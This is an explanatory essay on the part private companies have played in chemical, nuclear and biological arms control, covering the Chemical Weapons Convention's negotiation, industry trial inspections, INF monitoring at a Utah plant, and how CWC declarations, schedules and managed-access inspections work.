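# Private companies in arms control: chemical, nuclear and biological weapons, and what they suggest for AI developers

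## What arms control asks of private companies

Arms control is the limiting of weapons by agreement, usually through treaties between states. Some treaties ban a class of weapon, others cap its numbers, and the more demanding ones let foreign inspectors check that the parties comply. Only states sign these treaties, but private companies make and sell much of the technology that can be used to produce chemical, nuclear and biological weapons, mostly for other purposes. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study written for the US Congress, gives the example of thiodiglycol, a solvent used in ballpoint pen ink that one chemical step turns into mustard agent. A government that has promised never to make mustard agent, and wants to check that other governments are keeping the same promise, therefore eventually has to pay attention to companies that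 supply ink.

Technology with both peaceful and weapons uses is usually called dual-use technology. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, 2016) shows that official definitions differ in emphasis. The European Commission's definition is based on the item and covers anything, including software, that can serve both civil and military purposes. The US National Academy of Sciences, writing about biology in 2004, focused on the user, since the same technique can serve human betterment or bioterrorism. A customs office can work from a list if the definition is based on items, but a definition based on users requires someone to judge the customer. In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* found no agreement among states on whether advanced AI counts as dual-use. The US executive order then in force applied the label to general-purpose models, but the EU's AI Act did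 not use it.

### Three treaties

A regime is the set of treaties, organisations, export rules and norms that govern one kind of weapon. The nuclear, biological and chemical regimes each centre on one treaty.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), dated 1 July 1968, is a partial ban. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The five nuclear powers of the time kept theirs and promised not to help anyone else get them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna runs a system of accounting and inspections, called safeguards, to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. The treaty does not require the five nuclear powers to accept safeguards on their own civilian plants, though the United States volunteered some.

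The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature on 10 April 1972, bans all parties equally from developing, producing or stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. No international body verifies compliance. Harris's *Concluding Observations* compares the nuclear and biological regimes measure by measure in a table, which lists IAEA safeguards for the nuclear regime and "No" for the biological one. States later tried and failed to add a protocol with declarations and visits.

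Of the three treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) reaches furthest into ordinary commerce. It opened for signature in January 1993, after some two decades of negotiation, and came into force on 29 April 1997. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of chemical weapons in war but left states free to make and stockpile them. The CWC bans their development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use, and applies the same rules to all parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague verifies that states destroy old stocks and that the chemical industry's activities are peaceful.

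### From the treaty to the factory gate

The CWC is also the clearest example of how a promise between governments becomes a duty for companies. A government signs the treaty and then ratifies it, which in the United States takes two thirds of the Senate. The treaty then binds only the government, so the Convention requires each state to pass its own law forbidding individuals and companies to do what the treaty prohibits, as the OPCW explains. The state must also name a National Authority, an office that deals with both the OPCW and domestic industry. In a country with little chemical industry, this may be one or two people inside a ministry, while a country with a large chemical industry may set up a separate agency.

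The National Authority collects figures from companies on the listed chemicals they make, process or use, and sends them to the OPCW in The Hague as the state's declaration. OPCW inspectors visit some of the declared sites to check the figures. In Britain, the law is the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, and the National Authority is part of the energy ministry, DESNZ. DESNZ tells firms in its guidance that the UK submits detailed declarations every year and that most, but not all, declared industrial sites are eligible for inspection.

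Any step in this process can fail. Before the treaty took effect, the Office of Technology Assessment found problems at several steps. US export law required a licence before certain foreign nationals could inspect a chemical plant, and getting one took as long as six months, whereas the inspectors would come at a few days' notice. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies, as well as citizens, from unreasonable searches, so a firm might go to court to keep the inspectors out unless Congress settled the question first. Many smaller firms also did not know that the treaty applied to them. In early 1993 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency invited 2,400 companies to seminars in five cities, and 110 of them sent people.

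The United States is responsible under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) for every company on its territory, including foreign-owned ones, so one firm's concealment or refusal to cooperate could put the whole country in breach of the treaty. A US-owned plant abroad is mainly the host government's responsibility under the CWC.

### Three roles for a company

A company can meet a regime as an inspected party, a gatekeeper or a rule-shaper.

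An inspected party is a firm whose sites or records somebody else checks. Under the CWC, for example, a large producer of thiodiglycol has to report its output and admit inspectors, first for a baseline visit and then up to twice a year.

A company acts as a gatekeeper when it controls who gets a product. Harris reports that exporters of nuclear power plants have committed to screening customers' orders for dual-use items, as have two trade associations in synthetic biology, the industry that builds genetic material to order. The firm decides whether to sell, often before any official has heard of the customer.

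A rule-shaper influences the content of the rules. Chemical trade associations did this when their experts helped the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) work out how inspectors should operate in a commercial plant.

One firm can play all three roles or only some of them, and the three regimes differ in this respect. A company's influence over the terms of inspection need not depend on whether it is inspected. Chemical manufacturers were inspected and also had influence. Nuclear operators outside the five nuclear powers have lived with international inspectors for decades, but where private firms have a stake in nuclear policy, Harris observes, governments generally deal with those interests in their own internal deliberations. American drug and biotechnology companies never came under routine international inspection for biological weapons, yet Harris cites their opposition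 to on-site inspections as an example of economic interests blocking new controls. It is harder to say how much that opposition contributed to the protocol's failure, since governments had objections of their own.

### Inspections and trade secrets

Verification means checking, by declarations, inspections or measurements, that the parties to an agreement keep it. A declaration is a state's formal report of relevant sites, materials or activities, based on data its companies supply. A routine inspection is a visit to a declared site and requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. Because routine inspections cannot find undeclared plants, the CWC also allows challenge inspections, in which a state that suspects another of a violation can request a visit to any site on the other's territory, declared or not. (The draft protocol to the BWC included a similar measure, called a challenge investigation.)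 Requesting a challenge inspection amounts to a public accusation, which governments have been reluctant to make. As of 2021, no state had requested one under the CWC.

All of these methods rely on disclosure, which worries companies. A plant's equipment, its records and samples from its pipes could show that it is not making nerve agent, but they also show how it makes its actual products. Some of this is confidential business information, meaning trade secrets and other data that would help a competitor, and the inspection team may well include citizens of countries where competitors are based. Declarations carry the same risk even before an inspection, because production figures are useful to competitors.

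The Office of Technology Assessment called a tradeoff between verification and secrecy unavoidable, and reported that trade secrets were the chemical industry's main concern about inspections. But there are many other ways to steal a trade secret, and the office thought treaty inspections might add only marginally to the threat. It also noted that, despite all the talk of protecting industry, military and intelligence secrets had been a much bigger problem in the CWC negotiations.

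The working compromise is managed access, which sets negotiated limits on what inspectors see but requires that their questions be answered in some other way. If a process depends on a secret catalyst, the managers can decline to give a sample from the middle of the process, where the catalyst is, and offer samples of the raw material and the finished product instead. If the inspectors want to see a room outside the agreed area, the managers can take time to cover the sensitive equipment before showing them the room. They can also open additional records. Refusing without offering an alternative looks like concealment, so the firm has a reason to find one.

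Managed access is more than a right to hide things because it includes a duty to offer inspectors another way to get their answer. It therefore works only where another way exists. At a chemical plant one usually does, because nerve agents and their breakdown products leave traces that an instrument can detect without anyone learning the recipe for the plant's legitimate product.

### Soviet inspectors in Utah

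Before the CWC, arms control affected private firms very little. Agreements mostly limited deployed weapons, which belong to governments, and the IAEA's safeguards applied to fairly few civilian nuclear sites. The nearest thing to a precedent in the United States was the Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

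The INF Treaty opened only two or possibly three contractor-run US plants to Soviet inspectors. The Office of Technology Assessment counted two: a Martin Marietta factory for missile launchers in Middle River, Maryland, and a Hercules Corporation missile plant in Magna, Utah. The treaty's text, in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, exempted missile factories from ordinary inspections but not launcher factories. Its list of sites, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, includes a second American launcher factory, Air Force Plant 19 in San Diego. In July 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported Soviet inspectors arriving at a General Dynamics plant in San Diego, probably the same place.

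Hercules faced by far the heaviest inspection, because of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals. That plant had assembled the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty permitted. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike, so the negotiators agreed to station American inspectors at the plant's gates. The United States designated Hercules Plant Number 1 in Utah for the same treatment "for reasons of reciprocity", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Utah plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, one of the banned American missiles, until June 1987. Neither country had agreed before to round-the-clock foreign inspection of its arms factories, according to the Federation's *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, and plant managers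 had no experience with it.

Up to 30 Soviet inspectors could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could not enter the plant, where Hercules went on making other rocket motors. The company and the US government's new On-Site Inspection Agency began building a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around 185 acres. Any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, or its longest stage, had to leave by a single road. Some 400 to 500 trucks and other vehicles went in and out each week, and the inspectors could monitor every one that left and look inside those whose cargo exceeded a set size. All the plant's employees received training on the treaty and on security. The Federation of American Scientists account calls the monitoring of a private industrial plant "extraordinary". It records that the agency's head, General Lajoie,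 praised the company's cooperation "after a difficult start".

A private firm, Hughes Technical Services, did much of the inspecting at Votkinsk under a $1.8 million contract to supply up to 23 of the 30 Americans there.

Hercules was an unusual private company in arms control because its plant made missile parts for the government that had signed the treaty. A missile stage is also several metres long, so inspectors at the gate can look for one with measuring equipment without learning what goes on inside the plant, which protects the company's secrets. By contrast, ordinary commercial equipment can make chemical weapons, in plants whose owners may never have had a defence contract, and inspectors who stay at the gate would learn very little. The CWC also affected far more plants. By the Office of Technology Assessment's preliminary figures, at least 10,000 American plants made enough organic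 chemicals to fall under its reporting rules.

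## How chemical manufacturers helped write the Chemical Weapons Convention

By the 1990s, the American chemical industry's main trade association was urging the Senate to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which would let foreign inspectors into its members' plants. The industry had thousands of plants at stake, and it had successfully opposed a much less strict treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons. Chemical firms, some of which had made poison gas during the First World War, lobbied the Senate not to ratify the Protocol, and the United States did not do so until 1975.

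### Agent Orange, Bhopal and binary weapons

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the change came about because the outcry over the Vietnam War convinced chemical companies that military work could seriously damage their public image. Dow Chemical made napalm, and in 1966 and 1967 students held hundreds of demonstrations against the company's recruiters on American campuses. Seven firms made Agent Orange, a herbicide contaminated with dioxin, which US forces sprayed to strip the leaves from forests. Veterans who blamed the herbicide for their illnesses sued the manufacturers, who settled in 1984 for about $180 million, of which Monsanto paid nearly half.

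One night in December 1984, a storage tank at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, overheated and released methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas that drifted over the city and killed thousands of people. The plant had nothing to do with weapons, but the disaster probably hurt the chemical industry's reputation.

The United States stopped producing chemical weapons in 1969 but authorised limited production of binary weapons in 1986, as Ross, Sams and Wright (1991) recount in *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons*, a report for the US government. A binary weapon keeps two less dangerous chemicals apart until it is fired, when they mix and form a nerve agent. The US Army wanted these weapons and needed private suppliers for some of the ingredients. In 1990, American manufacturers, including Occidental Chemical, refused to sell it thionyl chloride, an ordinary industrial chemical,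 for weapons. The government considered forcing a sale but backed down, and it did not try to buy the chemical abroad.

That May, the United States offered to stop all production of binary weapons. The companies' influence on this offer is hard to judge, because Washington and Moscow were already close to an agreement on destroying their chemical stockpiles, which they signed on 1 June.

### Into the negotiations

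The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the industry's main trade association, began supporting negotiations for a ban in 1978, when it was still called the Manufacturing Chemists' Association. Its members owned more than 90 percent of American chemical production capacity. The Office of Technology Assessment gave three reasons for the decision. The companies no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no business to lose. They thought they would do better by helping to shape the treaty than by waiting for diplomats to finish it. They also stood to improve their public image by supporting a ban and to damage it badly by opposing one.

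But Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the talks written for the UN's disarmament research institute, found that the industry took an interest "at a relatively late stage". His explanation was that the negotiations sped up so much from 1986 and 1987 that a treaty was suddenly within reach. The two accounts are compatible if the association endorsed the idea in 1978 but did little about it until the treaty looked likely.

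The timing suggests that a change in Soviet policy helped persuade the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) to back the treaty. The Soviet Union had resisted intrusive inspections for years, but in August 1987 its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said that it would accept them at short notice with no right of refusal. It later agreed to an American proposal for inspections anywhere within 48 hours. On 12 October 1987, the CMA's board formally adopted a policy of working for the treaty. The board also wanted the US government to press for protection of trade secrets, and it opposed any extension of the checks then planned for commercial plants, arguing that no routine system could be foolproof.

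The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) set up a working group of senior executives from ten major companies, which met regularly with US officials. Will Carpenter, a vice president in Monsanto's agricultural business, chaired the group. Company experts also travelled to Geneva, where the Conference on Disarmament, a forum of about 40 states, was negotiating the treaty. In a letter printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Ban Negotiation Issues* (1992), the CMA said its members had made frequent trips there over five years and had advised other countries' delegations as well as the American one.

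### The Canberra conference

In March 1989, the United States and Australia announced a conference of governments and chemical companies. It was originally meant to address the trade in ingredients and equipment for chemical weapons. Many non-aligned countries disliked this because they regarded export controls as discriminatory and a threat to their own chemical industries. Bernauer explains that the organisers changed the topic because of the risk of a boycott, and made the conference about support for the treaty instead.

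The Government-Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons met in Canberra from 18 to 22 September 1989, with about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries. The companies represented had about 95 percent of the world's chemical production capacity. Their representatives discussed inspections, trade secrets and the design of the future inspectorate with the diplomats from Geneva, and jointly promised to work with governments for a global ban.

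The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that the major producers had been divided over inspections, and that the statement followed months of private negotiations between the American, European, Japanese and Australian industries. Developing countries were the last to agree, because they feared that a ban would hold back their economies. Tom Reynolds, the chief Australian industry delegate, said it was the first time the world's chemical industry had "ever made a statement on anything".

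Besides a pledge to support the treaty, the conference produced an international industry forum that met regularly in Geneva and replaced the earlier informal meetings. Trade associations from the United States, Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain took part. The Office of Technology Assessment credited the forum with several treaty provisions that limit how intrusive inspections can be and protect trade secrets. In Carpenter's words, the industry managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what would work technically.

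Carpenter had an obvious reason to say so, as did the politicians who later praised the industry's contribution while asking the Senate to ratify the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment, which was advising Congress on how to deal with the industry, had less reason to flatter chemical companies, but it also concluded that they had helped shape the inspection procedures.

### Trial inspections

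Governments and companies tested those procedures in trial inspections, rehearsals at real plants. By March 1989, the United States, Sweden, Hungary, Italy, the Soviet Union and Brazil had all held such inspections (Lewis 1989, *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban*, New York Times). Two years later, Ross and colleagues analysed more than 40 trial inspections at military and civilian sites. Soviet delegations had also visited two commercial plants in the United States, an Akzo plant in West Virginia and DuPont's Chambers Works in New Jersey, under a separate US-Soviet agreement.

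West Germany held its trial inspection on 9 February 1989, at a plant that would have been very convenient for a government that wanted to cheat. According to the report in the papers of the Conference on Disarmament (1989), the inspectors were interested in one chemical, an ingredient for medicines, pigments and resins that was also on the draft treaty's list of chemicals to monitor. The plant, part of a large chemical complex, made about 30 other products on the same equipment, and its managers could switch to a different product within a week. It made about 100 tonnes of the chemical a year, in short runs that took up only a few weeks, and could have made ten times as much.

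The inspectors first visited on 24 January to settle the rules. Inspectors and managers sorted the firm's secrets into two groups. Inspectors could read documents about quantities, but had to leave them locked up at the plant. They would not see reaction conditions, such as temperature, pressure and additives, because these were central to the firm's know-how and irrelevant to the treaty.

Five inspectors took samples, measured the contents of a storage tank and compared the firm's declaration with its receipts, sales lists, weight cards and plant diary. The firm concealed the names of its customers and suppliers but showed which countries had received the product. The inspectors combined their samples and tested the mixture for phosphorus, arsenic, sulphur, chlorine and aromatic compounds. According to the managers, the plant's own materials contained none of these. Chemical warfare agents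 typically contain at least one, so the test could reveal an agent without revealing how the firm made its product. The test detected none of the five, and the quantities matched the declaration within the margin of error.

The German officials considered the trial a success, but they found it difficult to follow one product through pipes and tanks that served many. The firm could also have made the same chemical elsewhere in the complex, outside the area the inspectors were allowed to see, so the officials thought accounts covering more of the site would be better evidence than a tour of one unit. They trusted the paperwork because a large company's records depend on each other in so many ways that faking them consistently would be very hard. They warned that this didn't apply to small firms or isolated plants.

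More went wrong in France the following month. The French plant made none of the chemicals on the relevant list, so the organisers treated one of its ordinary products as if it were listed. Three chemists acted as inspectors. They took notes only in notebooks with numbered pages, which the plant collected every evening, and a plant representative had to check any communication with the outside world. The inspectors had planned to have staff take samples at agreed points, but the plant's laboratory was too busy to analyse them in time. They used air samples instead, which an outside laboratory analysed after the inspection.

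The plant had also tested the inspectors by deliberately diverting a small amount of an intermediate, a chemical made on the way to the final product. The inspectors caught the diversion, presumably through the plant's accounts, since the laboratory results came too late to help. To check the accounts for discrepancies, they had needed monthly figures going back several years. When they raised the matter, the plant's representative said it was an undeclared sale to meet market demand, and in a real inspection they would have had to decide whether to believe that explanation.

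The exercise took seven days, including two for the inspection itself. It did not interrupt production, but supervisors spent the equivalent of three months of a plant manager's time on it. The French recommended mobile laboratories, a team of four that included someone who understood accounting, and 48 hours' notice.

Particular clauses of the treaty are difficult to trace to particular trials. The draft already provided for a first visit and an agreement with each plant before the Germans and French tested these provisions, and the final text keeps both for plants of this kind. It also sets the notice period for these plants at 48 hours, as the French had recommended. Inspectors can ask for access to other parts of a site to clear up ambiguities, subject to agreement, which partly addresses the Germans' worry about the rest of the complex.

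British practice inspections had a clearer influence. By late 1990, the British had held six practice challenge inspections, including some at nuclear weapons sites. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990) describes how, in the early ones, the hosts gave access only little by little, and the inspectors grew frustrated and more suspicious, especially when they had fought to enter a building that turned out to be empty. The British therefore tried letting the inspectors choose where to look. At an air force base where nuclear weapons were stored, the inspectors could enter any 20 percent of the bunkers after staff had covered the sensitive equipment. The hosts could not predict which bunkers they would choose, so hiding chemical weapons in any of them would have been risky, yet the inspectors never learned what the whole site contained. Cooper, who advised the British delegation in Geneva,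 called this "random selective access". The CWC's rules for challenge inspections now list it as one of the ways to protect sensitive sites.

### The proposal of June 1991

The draft treaty directed routine inspections at plants that made particular dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. In June 1991, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) and its foreign counterparts proposed that inspections cover every plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients, whatever it made, and that the plants to be inspected be chosen at random.

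The industry's proposal to open more of its plants to inspection made sense for the firms already on the list, even though the CMA had opposed extending the checks in 1987. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the inspectorate can manage 300 visits a year. If 600 plants are eligible, each can expect a visit every two years, but if 6,000 are eligible, each can expect one every twenty years. A firm on the original list then receives a tenth of the visits, and its competitors in other countries share the burden. Both benefits were worth having, given how much time the French trial had taken.

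The proposal also made good sense for security. A government that wanted to make nerve agent in secret would have reason to avoid the plants that inspectors regularly visit and use an ordinary one. Random selection would create some risk of inspection there too. However, the industry attached the condition that the procedures let companies protect their legitimate business interests. Its members had hosted several trial inspections by then, which may have made them more confident that this was possible.

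The US government favoured the proposal at first, but changed its mind when it realised that some highly sensitive military facilities also produced or stored chemicals covered by the treaty. A broad definition would have exposed these facilities to routine international inspection, so American negotiators narrowed it. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower definition, to protect their young chemical industries. A year earlier, Pakistan had objected to a related idea for unscheduled visits, which it feared would become challenge inspections in disguise. The final treaty covered many more plants than the earlier draft, but fewer than the industry had suggested.

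The episode suggests that the companies' influence was considerable but limited. They moved the negotiators a long way on a central question, but their own government overruled them when their proposal threatened to expose military secrets.

### The fight over ratification

In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment thought chemical producers were unlikely to oppose the treaty publicly, because a ban was so popular. It expected them to fight over the details of the law implementing the treaty instead. This was mostly right about the big producers, but other businesses publicly opposed the treaty.

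By August 1996, the Chemical Manufacturers Association was publicly arguing with Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, over how much the treaty would cost businesses. The Clinton administration had hoped for a vote that September, but asked the Senate to postpone it after Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, came out against the treaty.

Helms held a hearing on the treaty's effects on business on 15 April 1997, two weeks before it was due to come into force. *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's record of the hearing, lists business witnesses on both sides. The magazine publisher Steve Forbes led the opposition. Helms also called Wayne Spears, owner of a manufacturing company in California, Ralph Johnson of the Dixie Chemical Company in Houston, and Kevin Kearns of the United States Business and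 Industrial Council. Fred Webber, president of the CMA, spoke for ratification.

Helms argued that the CMA did not speak for business. It had 191 members, but the treaty would affect at least 3,000 companies and perhaps 8,000, many of which had never heard of it. He warned of industrial espionage and unconstitutional searches. He also quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who had told the committee the week before that big companies get along well with big government. Rumsfeld thought their ability to cope with regulation even protected them from smaller competitors.

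Joe Biden, the senior Democrat on the committee, replied with a count of the sites affected. Only 11 American facilities handled chemicals on the strictest list, fewer than 35 came under the second list and about 100 under the third. Up to 1,800 more companies made large amounts of other organic chemicals and had to report them, usually on a short form that industry representatives had helped design. He said the treaty exempted oil refineries, explosives makers and plastics companies, among others. One of the letters a critic of the treaty submitted at the hearing came from an oil refiner. But the opponents had some reason to doubt the exemptions, because the treaty's members were not due to confirm some of them until May.

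Webber acknowledged that his industry had begun with "many of the same concerns" as the critics. He told the senators that the industry had helped write the rules on inspections and record-keeping and had tested them repeatedly. The White House quoted him in a fact sheet, *Industry, business support CWC*, where it also cited seven trial inspections by the CMA and said it expected about 140 American companies to face routine inspections. The fact sheet listed other supporters, including the drug and biotechnology associations, which later resisted routine visits under the biological weapons protocol.

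Rumsfeld's argument is worth taking seriously because it gives big companies a selfish reason to want the treaty, which is that the rules would burden their smaller rivals. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that the reporting rules would burden small firms more, relative to their size. But the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 260 or so members were typically small businesses, also supported ratification. Biden credited the industry with helping to secure thresholds and exemptions that kept small producers out of the rules, which a large company trying to burden its small rivals would be unlikely to request. The 1991 proposal is better evidence for Rumsfeld's argument, since it would have exposed many more plants to inspection.

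According to Process Engineering's *Chemical weapons ban in force*, the Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26. That was seven more votes than the treaty needed.

### Why the industry supported the treaty

Chemical companies no longer had a weapons business to defend, which helps to explain why they did not fight the CWC as they had fought the Geneva Protocol. It does not explain why they sent executives to Geneva for five years, since plenty of other industries with no stake in chemical weapons did not do so. The companies' lack of a stake was also partly a choice, because some of them turned down the binary programme, which could have given them a new one.

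That choice makes more sense as an attempt to repair the industry's image. One Army order was worth little to a large company compared with the damage another Agent Orange could do to its reputation. Concern about reputation also fits the 1978 endorsement, which came soon after the Vietnam War. Bhopal came too late to explain that decision, though it may have influenced the board in 1987. Reputation is a less convincing explanation for the industry's work on the details. A company that only wanted good publicity could have announced its support and left the rest to the diplomats, since few people would ever learn who had worked on the rules for taking samples.

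Fear of a worse treaty explains the industry's detailed work much better than moral objection does. The industry became active when a treaty with intrusive inspections suddenly became likely, and it focused on the parts that could hurt it most, such as access to plants and the handling of trade secrets. The CMA's 1987 policy supported the treaty and listed the protections the association wanted. Individual executives may well have found chemical weapons abhorrent, as they said in Canberra, but that alone would not have required so much attention to confidentiality.

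Trade also mattered to the industry. The Canberra conference began as a discussion of trade in weapons ingredients, with export controls in the background. There, the industry said that a global treaty was the only solution to the problem of chemical weapons, and asked for one that protected the free exchange of chemicals. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the treaty might eventually lead the United States to relax its export controls for other members. It saw this as a strong incentive for the industry to support the treaty, although the full benefits were probably years away.

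By 1997 the companies faced a more immediate threat, because the treaty required its members to restrict chemical trade with countries that stayed out. The CMA estimated that if the Senate refused to ratify, American companies would have $500 million to $600 million a year in trade at risk. That was a lot of money for the firms concerned, but only about 0.2 percent of the American chemical industry's shipments in 1991. The threat gave the companies a good reason to lobby hard in 1997, ten years after the CMA's board had committed itself to the treaty.

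## How chemical plants are declared and inspected

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical, or precursor used to make one, counts as a chemical weapon unless somebody makes or keeps it for a permitted purpose, in a type and amount that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes, as reproduced by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. A cylinder of chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon if an army plans to drop it on a town.

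The rule also covers poisons that the treaty's drafters did not think of. In February 2026, five European governments announced that someone had poisoned Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, with epibatidine, a South American frog toxin that the treaty does not list. Fernando Arias, then Director-General of the OPCW, responded in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any toxic chemical, whether from an animal or a laboratory, is a chemical weapon if someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm people.

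### Three schedules and a fourth class

Inspectors cannot easily verify what an owner intends to do with a chemical, because a storage tank looks the same either way. The treaty therefore also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine who must report and whom inspectors may visit. The criteria appear in the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference.

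Schedule 1 lists chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard agent. Schedule 2 lists chemicals that could go into weapons but also have some legitimate uses, though not on a large commercial scale. One is thiodiglycol, the ink solvent. Schedule 3 chemicals have large commercial markets. They include phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics, and thionyl chloride, which American firms refused to sell to the US Army in 1990.

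A fourth class, which the treaty calls "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make no listed chemicals but produce organic chemicals in bulk. DESNZ, the British energy ministry, says in its guidance that such plants matter because their equipment is versatile. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt. Most of the plants the industry wanted to add to the inspection system in 1991 belong to this class.

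| Class | Must declare above (per year) | Open to routine inspection above (per year) | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams for most laboratories | All declared facilities | 24 hours | No general limit |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
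| Other chemical production facilities | 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The Schedule 1 rules are much stricter than the table shows. A whole country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals at any time, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The last row sets a lower threshold for phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine because many chemical warfare agents contain them. The inspectors and the host government can agree to extend a visit.

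The detail a firm must report also falls from one class to the next. A Schedule 2 plant reports exact quantities for each chemical, while a plant in the fourth class reports only a range for its total output, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. A competitor would learn very little from that range.

### A plant that makes ink solvent

Suppose a British plant makes 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year and sells it to ink manufacturers. Thiodiglycol is in the part of Schedule 2 with the highest thresholds, where the declaration threshold is one tonne, so the plant must declare its production. The plant is also well above the inspection threshold, which is 10 tonnes according to the treaty text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

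Each year, a company adds up the figures in its ordinary records, such as delivery notes, batch sheets and invoices. It sends the totals to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), which combines them with figures from other companies, universities and government laboratories. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, Britain has to declare the past year's activities within 90 days of the end of the year, and the coming year's Schedule 2 plans at least 60 days before that year begins. The declaration names the site and its owner, and gives the site's capacity and the amounts it made, used, imported and exported. It also describes what the chemical was for, but the company doesn't have to name its customers.

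The OPCW then decides whether to visit. A newly declared plant of this kind should receive an initial inspection. After that, the OPCW and the government normally negotiate a facility agreement, which sets out written rules for inspecting that site. For later visits, the OPCW considers how much risk the chemical and the plant pose, and what inspectors found the first time.

When the OPCW chooses the plant, it notifies the British government at least 48 hours before the inspectors arrive. The government has to acknowledge the message within an hour and then tell the company. Two days is enough time to find the right files and brief the staff, and it may also be enough to hide some things.

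The visit opens with a briefing, which the treaty limits to three hours. Guidance from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention includes the same limit. The managers describe the site, its safety rules and any areas where they want to restrict access. The inspectors then follow the chemical through the plant. They can look at where raw materials arrive, the pipes that feed the reactors, the outside of the reactors, the storage tanks and the waste treatment. They can also question staff and examine records.

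Much of an inspector's work is arithmetic. If a plant began the year with 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol, made 50 and sold 48, it should have 7 tonnes left. If the inspectors find 6.5, the managers have to account for the other half tonne. There may be an innocent explanation, such as residue in the pipes, a faulty meter or a discarded batch that failed quality control. The inspectors would check the waste records and perhaps the meter. Nuclear inspectors do similar sums, but with far stricter accounts.

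The inspectors check whether the quantities match the declaration, whether anyone has diverted thiodiglycol to a forbidden use, and whether the plant has made any Schedule 1 chemicals. The last check may require samples. Plant staff normally take them while the inspectors watch, and keep a portion. The inspectors can analyse the samples on site with portable equipment, using a reference database that held the mass spectra of 4,711 chemicals at the end of 2024.

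However, only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 involved sampling and analysis, compared with 11 in 2015 and none in 2021 and 2022, according to the OPCW's annual report (2025). A typical inspection therefore depends on paperwork and a tour of the equipment. The German officials who ran the 1989 trial inspection would have found this reasonable at a large company, whose records are hard to fake, but less so at a small one.

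Before the inspectors leave, they go through their preliminary findings with the managers and government officials. The inspectors have ten days to write a final report, which may contain only facts relevant to the treaty. The government can add comments before the report goes to the Director-General. If the report leaves doubts about compliance, the Director-General asks the government to explain. If the explanation is not good enough, the Director-General takes the matter to the OPCW's Executive Council, which consists of 41 member states and never deals directly with the company.

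### How managed access works

On the second day of the visit, an inspector might ask to see a neighbouring building where the firm is developing a new additive. The inspection is supposed to focus on the thiodiglycol plant, but inspectors can ask for access elsewhere on the site to clear up an ambiguity, such as the half tonne missing from the accounts.

If the facility agreement does not cover the building, the rules for managed access apply, and the hosts can use several measures listed in the treaty. Besides covering equipment, they can remove papers from offices and log off computers. They can restrict the analysis of samples to a search for listed chemicals and their breakdown products, so that the instrument reveals nothing about the additive. They can let the inspectors pick a few rooms at random, as the British did with their bunkers. In exceptional cases, they can admit only one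 inspector. They must still give the inspectors another way to check whatever they hold back.

These rights belong to the government rather than the company. The firm's managers may know which parts of the plant are secret, but the government officials who accompany the inspectors, called the host team in the United States (*15 C.F.R. Part 710*), have to negotiate for them. A firm therefore has good reason to explain its secrets to its own government before the inspectors arrive, though some firms may be reluctant to do that too.

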